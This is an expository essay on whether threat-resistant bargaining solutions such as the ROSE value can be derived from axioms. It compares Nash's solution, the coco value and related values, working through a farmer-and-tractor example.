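# Can Threat-Resistant Bargaining Solutions Be Derived from Axioms about Rational Agents?

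## Bargaining, threats and what a derivation would have to show

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies how parties divide the gains from an agreement when they prefer different agreements. A firm and a union may both prefer many possible contracts to a strike, but disagree about which to sign because a higher wage costs the firm money. A *bargaining solution* is a rule that assigns payoffs to the parties in every such situation it covers. Economists use these rules to predict wages and prices, and an arbitrator could use one to settle a dispute.

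Most of the well-known rules give a party more when it can hurt the other more, which is an uncomfortable feature. Some newer rules remove much of that advantage. The most developed of them is the ROSE value, which a writer using the name Diffractor published on the forum LessWrong in 2022. Diffractor showed that it has many attractive properties but had no argument that rational agents would arrive at it.

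### A tractor and a field

In a simple example, Alice farms a field and her neighbour Bob owns a tractor. Alice's only action is to go on farming, but she can pay Bob. Bob can *help* by ploughing her field, *keep* the tractor for his own work, or *harm* her by driving it over her crop.

| Bob's action | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Keep | 0 | 4 | 4 |
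| Harm | −20 | 0 | −20 |

A *strategic game* consists of a list of players, the actions open to each, and the payoffs for every combination of actions. This one has *transferable utility*, meaning that Alice and Bob value money alike and can pay each other. Their payoffs can therefore be meaningfully added together and shifted from one person to the other.

An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no change would make one party better off without making another worse off. Bob ploughs the field in every Pareto-optimal agreement, because ploughing produces a total of 10 and nothing else produces more than 4. Pareto-optimality does not determine the price. If Alice pays *p*, she ends up with 10 − *p* and Bob with *p*.

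A player's *maximin payoff* is the most they can guarantee themselves whatever the others do. Bob's is 4, because he can always keep the tractor. Alice's is −20, because she cannot stop him from wrecking the crop. Neither has reason to accept less than their maximin payoff, but this only limits the price to between 4 and 30.

To narrow it further, most theories start from the *disagreement point*, the payoffs the parties get if they reach no agreement. This point is often clear from the situation. For example, a buyer and a seller who cannot agree on a price go home with what they brought. It is less clear for Alice and Bob because Bob could do either of two things if talks fail, and most of the trouble about threats starts with this uncertainty.

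### Nash's solution

The mathematician John Nash set the model for deriving a rule from axioms in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He considered two people who are highly rational, know each other's tastes and have equal bargaining skill. He drew the possible agreements as a set of points in the plane, with one person's utility on each axis and the disagreement point at the origin. The set is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points) because the two people can always agree to choose between two agreements by tossing a weighted coin.

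Nash then set conditions on the point a solution selects. No other available point may be better for both people. If their positions are symmetrical, they get the same utility. Multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number does not change the selected outcome, since the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. Removing options the solution did not select does not change the selection either, a condition economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

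Only one rule meets all of these. Write *u* for a person's payoff from the agreement and *d* for the same person's payoff at the disagreement point. The rule is to choose the agreement that maximises the product of the two gains:

(*u*<sub>Alice</sub> − *d*<sub>Alice</sub>) × (*u*<sub>Bob</sub> − *d*<sub>Bob</sub>)

The proof begins by rescaling the utilities so that the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No available point can then have utilities that sum to more than 2, because if one did, some point on the line between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The whole set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the two people and has one side along the line where their utilities sum to 2. For that square, (1, 1) is the only solution that satisfies symmetry and the ban on waste. Cutting the square back to the original set removes only unselected options,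 so (1, 1) remains the solution.

When the parties have no money, their gains need not look equal. In Nash's illustration, Bill and Jack barter nine household objects, and the swap with the largest product of gains gives Bill 12 and Jack 5, each measured on his own scale. When the parties have money that both value alike, the rule is simpler. They do whatever maximises the total and split the gain over the disagreement point equally. If Bob would merely keep his tractor when talks fail, the disagreement point is 0 for Alice and 4 for Bob. An agreement raises the total from 4 to 10, so each gains 3 and Alice pays 7.

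Nash restricted this result to situations in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent. Bob's third option breaks the restriction.

### Why an option nobody wants can change the price

Suppose Bob announces that he will drive over the crop unless Alice accepts his terms, and both treat this as the disagreement point. Disagreement is now worth −20 to Alice and 0 to Bob. An agreement is worth 30 more in total, so splitting the gain equally gives each of them 15 and leaves Alice with −5 and Bob with 15. Bob ploughs her field as before, but the price has risen from 7 to 15, and Alice is worse off than if she had no neighbour.

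With an equal split and a largest total of *T*, Bob's payoff is

½ (*T* + *d*<sub>Bob</sub> − *d*<sub>Alice</sub>)

so the only thing about the disagreement point that matters to him is how far he is ahead of Alice there. Harm costs him 4 compared with keeping the tractor, but it costs her 20. His lead grows by 16 and his payoff by 8. If he found a way to do 40 worth of damage he would collect 25.

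The coco value, a solution for games with transferable utility, adjusts an equal split by who would win a contest of relative harm. Diffractor (2022), in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, gives the example of an option that its owner does not care about and that the other side would pay $1,000 to avoid. Under the coco value, that option brings its owner a payment of $500. People who agreed to divide their gains this way would always have a reason to invent nastier things to do to one another, because doing so would improve their terms.

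The second disagreement point is suspicious, however, because if talks collapsed, Bob would rather keep the tractor and earn 4 than wreck the crop and earn nothing. He threatens harm only because he expects Alice to give in. Diffractor concluded that a fallback should be taken seriously only if the other side would want to carry it out after negotiations failed.

That conclusion doesn't necessarily follow. If Bob can bind himself beforehand, say by signing a contract with a third party to wreck the crop if Alice refuses, then her refusal really would lead to harm. Nash wrote in 1953 that a theory with threats needs "a sort of umpire who will enforce contracts or commitments" (quoted in Serrano 2004, *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*). The price of ploughing the field differs by 8 depending on whether Bob has such an umpire, and Nash's 1950 axioms don't specify whether he does.

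### What "derive" could mean

Deriving a threat-resistant rule could mean proving a uniqueness theorem, predicting strategic play, or showing that the rule follows from the policy a rational agent would adopt. Doing one of these doesn't necessarily accomplish the others.

Nash's 1950 result is a **uniqueness theorem**. Its axioms restrict which outcomes the bargaining rule may return but don't describe how anyone negotiates. Such a theorem can persuade only readers who accept every axiom. Calling the axioms rational doesn't settle whether to accept them, because people can disagree about whose rationality is meant.

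Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, gives the example of an arbitrator who must award one indivisible item to one of two people. Nash's rule recommends a coin toss. But under the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions on individual choice under risk, the arbitrator must value the toss at the average of the two allocations. The arbitrator may therefore be indifferent to the toss but can never strictly prefer it to both allocations. Peitler therefore calls Nash's solution not rational, and proves that a different rule follows from the requirement that randomising neither helps nor hurts, together with some more familiar axioms. That rule scales each person's utility to run from 0 at the disagreement point to 1 at the best available outcome, and maximises the sum.

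The argument works only if a group should choose as a single rational person would. Many people think a coin toss is fairer than simply handing the item to one claimant. Peitler replies that they probably value having a public procedure, a way to break ties, or protection against a biased arbitrator, and that none of these requires preferring the lottery itself. Either way, the dispute is about fairness between claimants. Nash and Peitler both take the disagreement point as given, so neither theorem bears on whether Bob's threat should count.

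In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) described two ways to derive his solution for a broader class of games. One was from axioms. The other was to model the negotiation itself as a game, in which each step is a move and each player acts for their own advantage. The solution is then what the players get in equilibrium, when none of them could gain by changing strategy alone. Economists call the search for such models the Nash program, and it remains active. In 2020, Serrano published a rough count of 69 papers since 2006.

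How much such a model proves depends on its rules, because different rules give different prices even when both sides act rationally in their own interest. If Alice makes Bob a single final offer, she can get her field ploughed for slightly more than 4, since he prefers that to keeping the tractor. If Bob makes the final demand instead and cannot bind himself, Alice will pay up to 10, because she knows that if she refuses, he will keep the tractor and she will get nothing. If Bob can bind himself to harming her if she refuses, she will pay up to 30.

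A strategic derivation can also be too easy to construct. Serrano describes a game that works for any solution: if all the players name the payoffs that the solution recommends, they receive them, and otherwise something bad happens to everyone. Agreement is an equilibrium whichever solution is used, so the result teaches us nothing about the solution itself. Serrano is reluctant to call strategic results foundations, partly because the details of a negotiation game are so easy to change, and thinks the word fits the axioms better. Other economists hold that a solution's relevance depends mainly on having a strategic model behind it. Nash regarded the two approaches as complementary and wrote that each "helps to justify and clarify the other". For a threat-resistant rule, the danger is that the model produces a price free of threats only because the modeller has left the threats out, for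 example by giving Bob no way to commit himself to harm.

Decision theorists have also treated resistance to threats as a consequence of rational policy, by considering what an agent should do when others can predict it. The standard case is a blackmailer who foresees whether a target would pay and approaches only those who would. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), an agent called Fiona receives the blackmail and reasons that if her way of deciding led her to refuse, the blackmailer would have foreseen this and left her alone. So she refuses, and an accurate blackmailer never targets her. She also refuses if the blackmailer occasionally errs, with a probability of 0.0009 in the worked case, even when she has received the letter and can see the error. She does so because being the kind of agent that refuses is worth more to her than avoiding that rare loss.

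*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) contains a similar argument about whole policies. An *updateless* agent chooses its policy before it makes any observations and then sticks to it. Against a blackmailer who predicts its response, the best policy is to refuse. An agent that follows causal decision theory chooses the act with the best effects from now on. If it could choose what kind of agent would face the blackmailer, it would also choose one that refuses. The two approaches differ on whether refusing is still rational once the threat has arrived.

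If Bob knows that Alice will pay nothing extra because of the harm option, he has no use for it, since carrying it out would cost him 4. This is the most direct reason anyone has offered for resisting threats, but it falls well short of a bargaining solution because it does not determine whether Alice should pay 4, 7 or 10 for the ploughing. Bob may also adopt a policy, perhaps one of harming anyone who refuses him, whatever it costs. Alice also has to know which demands her policy covers. She would prefer not to face the demand "Pay me 7 or I will keep my tractor", but few people would call it blackmail.

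### The open question

The ROSE value (short for Random-Order Surplus Extraction) averages over who may commit first, and it does not change when players gain costless ways to destroy other people's payoffs. When Diffractor proposed it in 2022, a uniqueness proof already covered the special case in which one party can only pay, which is Alice's position. For games in which both sides can act, Diffractor left open, among other questions, whether the ROSE value is the only value that satisfies obvious axioms, and whether it or something analogous could follow from more primitive assumptions about agents.

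Answering the first question would take a theorem like Nash's. Its axioms would have to be "obvious", because a mathematician can nearly always find some list of axioms that singles out a favoured rule. A model of negotiation or an argument about policies could answer the second question, provided that the assumptions do not already rule out threats. The second question is also more permissive, because deriving some other threat-resistant rule from plausible assumptions about agents would answer it, though that result would also be a reason to give up the ROSE value.

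## The view that reasonable axioms reward threats

The best-known theorems about games like Alice and Bob's single out a rule that rewards threats, though their axioms each look reasonable on their own. Under this rule, Bob's harm option raises his price for ploughing from 7 to 15. The rule is older than the axioms and comes from a model that Nash published in 1953, three years after his theory for people who cannot hurt each other.

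### Choosing threats before bargaining

In the 1953 model, the players choose the disagreement point themselves. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) describes the version in which players can pay each other. Each player first declares a threat, the strategy they will carry out if negotiations break down. The payoffs from carrying out both threats are the disagreement point, and the players then split the gain over it equally, as in Nash's earlier theory.

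Under an equal split, a player benefits only from their lead at the disagreement point, so each picks the threat that makes this lead as large as possible. Whatever one player adds to their lead, the other loses, so the choice of threats is a *zero-sum game*. John von Neumann proved that every finite zero-sum game has a value: one player can guarantee winning at least that much on average, and the other can guarantee losing no more. In the tractor game Alice has only one action, so the value is Bob's largest lead.

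| Bob's threat | Alice if talks fail | Bob if talks fail | Bob's lead | Bob's payoff after bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Keep | 0 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Harm | −20 | 0 | 20 | 15 |

Bob therefore threatens harm. Without that option, he would threaten to keep the tractor.

The model needs Nash's umpire because Bob must be able to bind himself to a threat he would rather not carry out. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten later used this condition to distinguish two kinds of bargaining. Threats are *variable* if each side can choose among several ways to retaliate and commit itself to one, and *fixed* if the situation alone determines what happens without an agreement. Bob's price is 15 only if his threats are variable.

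Howard Raiffa proposed an arbitration scheme in 1953, and Ehud Kalai and Robert Rosenthal proposed another in 1978. These two models and Nash's each use a different bargaining rule in the second stage, and they give different answers when players have no money. When players can pay each other, all three give the same answer, as does a solution that Selten derived from axioms in 1960. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, regard this agreement as more than a coincidence. But it is weaker evidence than it looks. With money available, the different second stages all reduce to an equal split of the gain, and all three models share the disputed assumption that players choose their threats.

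### Cooperation and competition

Kalai and Kalai named the common solution the *cooperative-competitive value*, or coco value, and gave it a formula that contains no reference to threats. They split every two-player game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players receive the average of their payoffs, so they want the same thing. In the competitive part, each receives half the difference between their own payoff and the other's, so their interests are opposed. The two parts add up to the original game. The coco value is the highest payoff in the cooperative part plus the minmax value of the competitive part.

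Write *T* for the greatest total, and *δ* for the value of the zero-sum game in which the first player's payoff is their own original payoff minus the other's. The coco value is then

½*T* + ½*δ* for the first player and ½*T* − ½*δ* for the second.

With Bob as the first player, *T* is 10 and *δ* is 20, or 4 without the harm option.

The formula looks much more reasonable in games without sabotage. Kalai and Kalai use the example of two hot-dog sellers who each choose between an airport, where customers want 40 hot dogs a day, and a beach, where they want 100. The first seller earns $1 per hot dog and the second earns $2, and they share the customers if they choose the same place. Their combined earnings are highest, at $240, when the second takes the beach and the first takes the airport. If they compete, both go to the beach, where the second earns $100 and the first earns $50. The coco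 value therefore gives the second seller $120 + $25 = $145 and the first $95. The second seller threatens only to compete at the beach, which it would also do out of self-interest.

In another of their examples, two professional wrestlers can either fight for a $1,000 prize or choreograph the match and earn an extra $500 for a good show. If the stronger wrestler would win a real fight with probability 0.8, the coco value gives him $1,050 and his opponent $450. It would be strange if his ability to win had no bearing on his share.

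The coco value treats ordinary outside options the same way it treats Bob's option to cause harm. Suppose a manufacturer can sell through a distributor or, for less, to another buyer. Each extra dollar that the other buyer would pay above the cost of production gives the manufacturer 50 cents more and the distributor 50 cents less. A large part of the coco value's appeal is that nobody has to decide where competition stops and extortion begins, but for the same reason it rewards a player as much for being able to harm the other as for having another buyer.

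### Five axioms and a proof

Once players can sign binding contracts, a very large number of agreements can be equilibria, so self-interest alone does not select one. Kalai and Kalai use axioms to do the selecting. Five are enough when the players know all the payoffs:

- *Greatest total*: the players' payoffs add up to the most they can produce together.
- *Shift invariance*: adding a fixed amount to a player's payoff in every outcome adds the same amount to what the solution gives that player and leaves the other's payoff alone.
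- *Payoff dominance*: a player who is ahead of the other in every outcome does not receive less than the other.
- *Action monotonicity*: a player who gains an extra action never ends up with less.
- *Invariance to replicated strategies*: adding an action that only duplicates a random mixture of a player's existing actions changes nothing.

A sixth axiom, for games with private information, is that losing information never helps a player. The coco value is the only solution that satisfies all the axioms.

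The proof is easy to follow using the numbers from the tractor game. It shows that any rule satisfying the axioms gives Bob at least 15 and Alice at least −5. Since the total is 10, they must receive exactly those amounts.

The proof first shows that Bob gets at least 15. Suppose Alice gains a button that gives her −5 and Bob 15 whatever Bob does. By action monotonicity the button cannot make Alice worse off, and the greatest total is still 10, so it cannot make Bob better off. Removing all of Bob's actions except harm cannot make him better off either. Alice can then farm, which leaves her with −20 and Bob with 0, or press the button. Bob is 20 ahead in both cases. If 20 is added to Alice's payoffs, the two players are level in both cases, so payoff dominance requires the rule to treat them equally. (The axiom applies only to a strict lead, so the proof gives one player a tiny extra amount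 and lets it shrink to zero.) Undoing the shift puts Bob 20 ahead again, and with a total of 10 he gets 15. Neither change to the game could have raised his payoff, so he must have had at least 15 in the original game.

To find a lower bound on Alice's payoff, we can give Bob the same button. Having it cannot make him worse off, so it cannot make her better off. Bob's payoff now exceeds Alice's by −10, 4, 20 or 20, depending on what he does. If we add 20 to Alice's payoffs, she gets at least as much as Bob in every outcome, so payoff dominance requires that the solution also give her at least as much as Bob. Subtracting the 20 again leaves her with at least −5.

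The general proof has the same steps. When the best threat is a random mixture of actions, the proof uses invariance to replicated strategies to turn that mixture into a single action before deleting the others.

Bob's 15 comes from the reduced game, in which he can do nothing but wreck the crop and only Alice's button can save it. Action monotonicity then extends the 15 to the real game, where Bob could keep his tractor instead. Anyone who accepts the other four axioms but thinks 15 is too much has to reject action monotonicity.

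### More than two players

When there are more than two players, groups can threaten other groups. Harsanyi extended Nash's model to this case in 1963. A group's *threat power* is the value of the zero-sum game in which its members act together against everyone else to maximise their own total payoff minus the total payoff of the rest. The threat power of the whole set of players is the greatest total payoff they can achieve, because nobody is left to oppose them.

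A player's value is then the average threat power of the groups of each size that include the player, averaged over all sizes. With two players, this is the mean of *δ* and *T*, which is the coco value.

Harsanyi's procedure was complicated and was not derived from axioms. Kohlberg and Neyman provided the simpler formula above and a set of axioms that only this value satisfies. Four of the axioms adapt conditions that Lloyd Shapley had used for games between coalitions. *Efficiency* requires the payoffs to add up to the greatest possible total. *Symmetry* gives equal payoffs to players with identical payoffs and interchangeable strategies. The *null player* axiom gives nothing to a player who always receives zero and cannot affect anyone else's payoff. *Additivity* requires that when the same people play two unrelated games at once, each receives the sum of what the two games would give them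 separately.

The fifth axiom, *balanced threats*, is new. It requires that every player get zero if every group, including the group of all players, has zero threat power. Kohlberg and Neyman motivate it with an official who might use a public office to shift rewards from some people to others. If the official cannot shift any rewards, the office is worth nothing.

This is enough to leave Alice worse off because of Bob's threat, even though it sounds almost too weak to matter. Suppose Alice and Bob play a second, unrelated game alongside the tractor game, and neither has any choice in it. Alice receives 5 and Bob loses 15. The combined payoffs from the two games are as follows.

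| Bob's action | Alice | Bob | Total | Bob's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 15 | −15 | 0 | −30 |
| Keep | 5 | −11 | −6 | −16 |
| Harm | −15 | −15 | −30 | 0 |

The greatest total is 0, and so is the largest lead Bob can secure. Every threat power is therefore 0, so the balanced threats axiom gives both players 0. The second game's payoffs are fixed, so it is worth 5 to Alice and −15 to Bob. By additivity, the tractor game must be worth −5 to Alice and 15 to Bob.

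A rule that gives Bob only 7 in the tractor game, and treats fixed payments in the same way, would give him −8 and Alice 8 in the combined game, which would violate balanced threats. Kohlberg and Neyman deduce action monotonicity from their axioms rather than assuming it, so a defender of threat resistance who has rejected action monotonicity must also reject one of these five axioms. The natural one to reject is balanced threats. Bob can equal Alice in the combined game only by wrecking her crop and losing 4 himself, and someone who thinks such an act should not count will not agree that their positions are balanced.

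The general proof uses the same device. Every game has a companion game that cancels the threat power of every group, so balanced threats and additivity make the solution depend only on threat powers. Adding together very simple games can produce any pattern of threat powers. In some of these games, the members of a group receive 1 each if they all consent, and symmetry, efficiency and the null player axiom determine the payoffs. In the others, every member must name at least one person in the group, and each person named loses 1 per mention. Pairing such a game with a consent game brings all threat powers to zero, so the axioms determine its payoffs too. Dropping any of the five axioms allows other solutions.

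With three players, the value can reward threats even when nobody seems to have a conflict. In an example from Kohlberg and Neyman, players 1 and 2 each choose between two actions, and player 3 has no choice. All three players receive 2 if players 1 and 2 both choose the first action, 1 if both choose the second, and 0 if their choices differ, so all three want the same outcome. But player 1 has a threat power of −⅔ alone, an average of 4/3 in pairs, and 6 with everyone, which gives an overall average of 2 2/9. Player 2 gets the same, and player 3 gets 1 5/9. In effect, player 3 gives each of the others 2/9 not to spoil an outcome that they also want.

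Kohlberg and Neyman also use the value to estimate potential bribes, which could help in designing penalties. If an official can approve or reject a large number of equally profitable projects, but only all at once, the official's position is worth about a quarter of the total profit. Two officials together get about 42% if both must approve, and about 8.5% if either one's approval is enough. This is a sensible use for a measure of power, but the axioms are far from establishing that an arbitrator should pay people according to that measure, since nobody thinks the official deserves the bribe.

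### What a threat costs the person who makes it

The coco value and Harsanyi's extension of it restrain threats in one way, by counting the damage a threat would do to the threatener against the threatener. An older method ignores this damage. Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern valued each group by its maximin payoff, the most it could guarantee its members if everyone else tried to minimize that payoff. With two players, applying Shapley's formula to these values gives each player their maximin payoff plus half of the remaining gain.

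The older method starts from maximin payoffs of −20 for Alice and 4 for Bob and gives Alice −7 and Bob 17, which is worse for Alice than the coco value. It calculates Alice's guaranteed payoff using Bob's harm option and Bob's guaranteed payoff using his keep option, although Bob cannot choose both.

Suppose that driving over the crop would also do 10 worth of damage to the tractor. Bob's payoff from harm falls to −10, and his lead from harm falls to 10. Under the coco value he gets 10 and Alice gets 0. If the damage to the tractor reached 16, his lead would be 4, the same as from keeping the tractor, and the harm option would gain him nothing. The older method gives him 17 in all of these cases.

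The difference also matters in ordinary economics. Suppose two firms plan to collude, and that the low-cost firm would earn 25 as a monopolist and the high-cost firm 16. Either can flood the market and leave its rival with nothing, so both have a maximin payoff of zero and the older method gives each 12.5. But flooding the market is more expensive for the high-cost firm. Kohlberg and Neyman find that their value gives the low-cost firm its own monopoly profit minus half of its rival's, or 17, and gives the high-cost firm 8.

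Carpente, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2003) characterised the older method with its own axioms in *Values for strategic games in which players cooperate*, starting from zero-sum games. The minmax value is the only way of evaluating these games that meets a short list of conditions. A game in which nobody has a choice is worth its single payoff. Deleting a player's action does not change the value if the action is never better than some mixture of that player's other actions. Deleting any other action never helps the player who loses it. This last condition, called action monotonicity, is uncontroversial for zero-sum games, because an opponent who can only gain by hurting you will not treat you better when you have fewer options. It becomes questionable when the players can also gain by cooperating.

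Carpente and colleagues also gave axioms for a variant in which players cannot randomise, which can greatly reduce the payoff a player can guarantee. Suppose one of a player's two actions yields 5 or 0 and the other yields 1 or 4, depending on what the opponent does. The player can guarantee 2.5 by randomising, but only 1 otherwise. Neither version accounts for how much carrying out a threat would hurt the threatener, and Kalai and Kalai criticise the maximin approach for this. In their example, a player can reduce the other's payoff from 2 to 0, but only at an enormous loss to herself. The maximin approach gives her 3 out of a total of 4, however large that loss becomes, while the coco value gives each player 2.

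The coco value still rewards a threat whenever it would hurt the other side more than the person making it would be hurt, even if, like Bob's, nobody would want to carry it out.

The charge also supports a defence of the coco value from the comments on Diffractor's series about bargaining. One commenter thought that the ugliness of threats was no reason to reject the solution, because we dislike them out of empathy and morality. Empathy is part of people's preferences, so the payoffs should already include it. Morality, on this view, reflects bargains that people have already struck, and talk of threats disturbs us because it seems to cancel those bargains. The point about empathy works in the tractor game. If Bob would be as upset by ruining Alice's crop as by 10 worth of damage to his tractor, his price falls from 15 to 10. But he could then earn 5 more by ceasing to care about her.

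### Threats that unfold over time

Alice and Bob are neighbours, so they will bargain again next year. In a *stochastic game*, the players' actions affect both their immediate payoffs and the situation they face next. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (Chen, Richley and colleagues, 2026) extended Harsanyi's value to such games in two ways.

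One extension, HS-S, computes threat powers by having each group play against everyone else for the rest of the game. It is the only solution that satisfies the stochastic versions of the axioms above and gives every player at least their maximin payoff. The paper replaces the balanced threats axiom with a related one, *weak balanced threats*, under which all players get equal payoffs in every situation if no group smaller than the whole has any threat power in any situation.

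The other extension, Coco-S, treats each situation as a one-off game whose payoffs include the discounted value of whatever comes next, and applies Harsanyi's value to that game. With three or more players it can violate weak balanced threats. It instead satisfies *Markov consistency*, which requires the payoffs in each situation to equal the one-off solution when the players expect the same rule to apply in future. Chen and colleagues proved that this determines a unique answer for all two-player games and for three-player games with two situations, and they conjecture that it always does.

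The two extensions agree when there are only two players, because the sum of the players' payoffs and the difference between them then evolve separately. If Alice and Bob face the same tractor game every year and value each year's payoffs at 90% of the previous year's, both extensions multiply the one-year result by ten, so Bob's position is worth 150 and Alice's is worth −50. Playing over many years raises the question of how far ahead threats should extend, but it does not make threats less profitable.

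### Can an extra option make someone worse off?

Kalai and Kalai defend action monotonicity with a story about two neighbours who share a lawn. If exactly one of them waters it, that person gets 1 and the other gets 5. If neither or both water it, each gets nothing. The coco value gives each neighbour 3, because one waters the lawn and the other pays them 2.

Then one neighbour's sprinkler breaks. The other would still rather water than let the grass die, since 1 is better than nothing. If the solution followed this reasoning, the neighbour with the broken sprinkler would get 5 and the one who waters would get 1. Kalai and Kalai object that it is unfair for the person who can't water to come out ahead of the one who can, and that this gives both neighbours a reason to break their own sprinkler first. Under action monotonicity, nobody can gain by destroying their own options, and the coco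 value still gives each neighbour 3.

They also reply to the objection that the neighbour with the broken sprinkler could walk away and wait for the grass to be watered. They point out that the other neighbour could walk away first, after leaving a gardener with irrevocable instructions to water only in return for $4. Each side has a commitment that would win it 5 if the other gave in, and an arbitrator has to balance the two commitments. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, add that an arbitrator has good reason not to punish people for revealing more options, because more options can mean a larger total.

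Kalai and Kalai also concede an important exception, in which the neighbour with the working sprinkler owns the lawn and the other merely enjoys looking at it. The payoffs are the same, but it may now seem unfair for the owner to demand money for watering her own grass, and the outcome with payoffs of 1 and 5 may be more reasonable. No rule based only on actions and payoffs can give different answers for the two lawns. Intuitions about threats seem to depend heavily on who is entitled to what, which the axioms do not establish.

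Diffractor uses the game of Chicken to reject action monotonicity. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 4. If both swerve, each gets 1, and if they crash, each gets -10. When both can swerve, the drivers are in identical positions, and a fair rule would give each of them 2. If one car never had a steering wheel, a sensible opponent will swerve, and the driver who can't swerve gets 4. Adding a steering wheel would let the opponent demand that this driver sometimes swerve, so the extra option would make the driver worse off.

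Diffractor answers the uniqueness proof with the same reasoning. You might pay a great deal to someone whom pure chance had locked into harming you, but it does not follow that you should pay as much to someone who could do something else. The proof relies on that inference at the step where Bob regains his other actions.

Chicken is not an independent test of the axiom, though. The coco value gives each driver 2 even when one has no steering wheel, because the other can threaten to go straight and crash, which would wipe out the lead of the driver who can't steer. Diffractor's verdict that the driver who can't steer should get 4 assumes that a sensible opponent would get nothing for making that threat, so the example will not convince someone who thinks such threats should count.

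Incentives don't settle whether to keep action monotonicity either, since keeping it rewards Bob for inventing worse things to do to Alice, while giving it up can reward people for disabling themselves, as with the broken sprinkler. Diffractor's driver lacks a steering wheel through no fault of their own, but a rule based only on the available actions must treat them the same as a driver who threw the wheel out of the window.

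A commenter on Diffractor's post defended the axiom more directly. An updateless agent can adopt the policy of going straight whatever happens, so a driver with a steering wheel can do everything that a driver without one can, and the extra option need not hurt. On this view, it is not absurd to calculate the coco value as if Bob could only do harm, because he could have adopted exactly that policy. The commenter was also uneasy with Diffractor's dismissal of threats that nobody would want to carry out, because Diffractor judged them only from the moment after talks had failed.

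The same commenter pointed out that basing the disagreement point on what people would want to do if talks failed gives them a reason to change what they want. If Bob came to enjoy wrecking crops enough to value it at 5, he would do it after talks failed, so the threat would affect the disagreement point. The commenter did not think this was a very strong argument, since people may also gain by changing their preferences under the coco value.

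The reply about policies works best for a driver who can settle on a policy first and whose opponent can recognise it. If both drivers reason this way, both go straight and crash, so being able to adopt the policy does not determine who gets the 4. Victims of threats can also adopt a policy of refusing.

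## The view that a threat-resistance axiom should replace action monotonicity

Giving up action monotonicity removes the proof that Bob should get 15 for ploughing, but it doesn't supply another price. Diffractor first tried to find one by changing the disagreement point, which gives Bob 7, and later added an axiom about threats. For games like Alice and Bob's, in which one party acts and the other can only pay, Diffractor proved that this axiom and four others leave only one possible price, 4.

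### Falling back on ordinary self-interest

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor proposed keeping the equal split but requiring the fallback to be a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy is a best response to what the others do.

Alice has only one action, so in the equilibrium of the tractor game Bob does what he likes best and keeps the tractor. Splitting the gains equally from there gives Alice 3 and Bob 7, whether or not Bob could drive over the crop.

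Economists had used this kind of fallback before. Lundberg and Pollak (1993), in *Separate Spheres Bargaining and the Marriage Market*, modelled how married couples divide what they have. In their model, a couple who can't agree stay married but stop cooperating, in an equilibrium that reflects traditional gender roles, whereas other models assumed that they would divorce. The choice of fallback affects the model's policy predictions, such as whether it matters which parent receives a cash benefit.

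The idea also fits the arbitration scheme that Kalai and Kalai designed for the coco value. Players may refuse to use the arbitrator, and in one kind of equilibrium they all do so and play a Nash equilibrium of the original game. So even on their account, players could act in their own interest when there is no agreement.

### Two small changes that move the price

The equilibrium fallback protects Alice only as long as wrecking her crop is worse for Bob than keeping the tractor. Suppose a rival farmer offers Bob 4.01 to drive over the crop. Harm now gives Alice −20 and Bob 4.01, a cent more than he gets from keeping the tractor, so it becomes his best action if talks fail. An agreement would add 25.99 to their combined payoff, and Bob's half of that would bring his payoff to about 17, which is 10 more than he would get without the rival's offer.

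A rule is *continuous* if tiny changes in payoffs never cause large changes in the solution. The equilibrium fallback isn't continuous, because it depends on what Alice gets from Bob's favourite action, and that can change abruptly when his favourite changes. Bob could exploit this by arranging the rival's offer himself. He would never have to wreck the crop, since Alice would pay him to plough instead.

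Under this rule, having a useful option can also leave Bob worse off. Suppose he discovers that he can plough a corner of Alice's field on his way to another job, which would give her 3 and him 4.1. He slightly prefers this to keeping the tractor at home, so it becomes the new fallback. Agreement now adds only 2.9 to the total, and Bob's price falls from 7 to 4.1 + 1.45 = 5.55.

Both results are easier to understand if we recall what happens when one side makes a single final offer. If Alice makes it, Bob gets 4. If Bob makes it and can't bind himself to harm her, he gets 10, because his favourite action would leave her with nothing. The equilibrium fallback gives him the average of these, 7. The rival's offer barely changes Bob's payoff when Alice makes the final offer, but raises it from 10 to 30 when he makes it. The chance to plough a corner changes the two payoffs to 4.1 and 7, because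 Alice depends less on a deal.

This makes it less obvious that the second fault is a fault. A seller often has to accept less when the buyer can manage without the deal, and Bob's new option lets Alice do so. But Bob would then have a reason to hide or destroy the option, even though using it would make them both better off than if he kept the tractor.

### When there are several equilibria

The fallback is clear in the tractor game because only Bob has a choice. When both sides can act, there may be several equilibria that favour different people. In Chicken, there is one equilibrium where the first driver goes straight and the second swerves, and another where they do the reverse. In each, the driver who goes straight gets 4 and the other gets 0. No agreement could raise the total above 4, so there is no gain to split, and the choice of fallback determines each driver's payoff.

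Diffractor preferred *correlated equilibria*, in which the players can coordinate through a shared random signal. For example, a traffic light coordinates two drivers, each of whom does best by obeying it if the other does. Finding a correlated equilibrium takes much less computation than finding a Nash equilibrium. A random choice between two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, so the possible fallback payoffs form a convex set, which is easier to handle mathematically.

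But this convexity widens the range of fallbacks. In Chicken, a suitably weighted coin can divide the 4 in any proportion, and every such division is a correlated equilibrium. A fair coin is attractive because the drivers are in identical positions, but most games have no such symmetry. Lundberg and Pollak's couples fall back on established gender roles, which come from custom rather than the payoffs.

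With more than two players, it is also unclear whether everyone outside a group would play against it as one large player or each act alone. The two assumptions can produce different fallbacks and so different shares of the gain. Diffractor thought the proposal dealt with the central problem but found it unsatisfactory because it left so many choices open.

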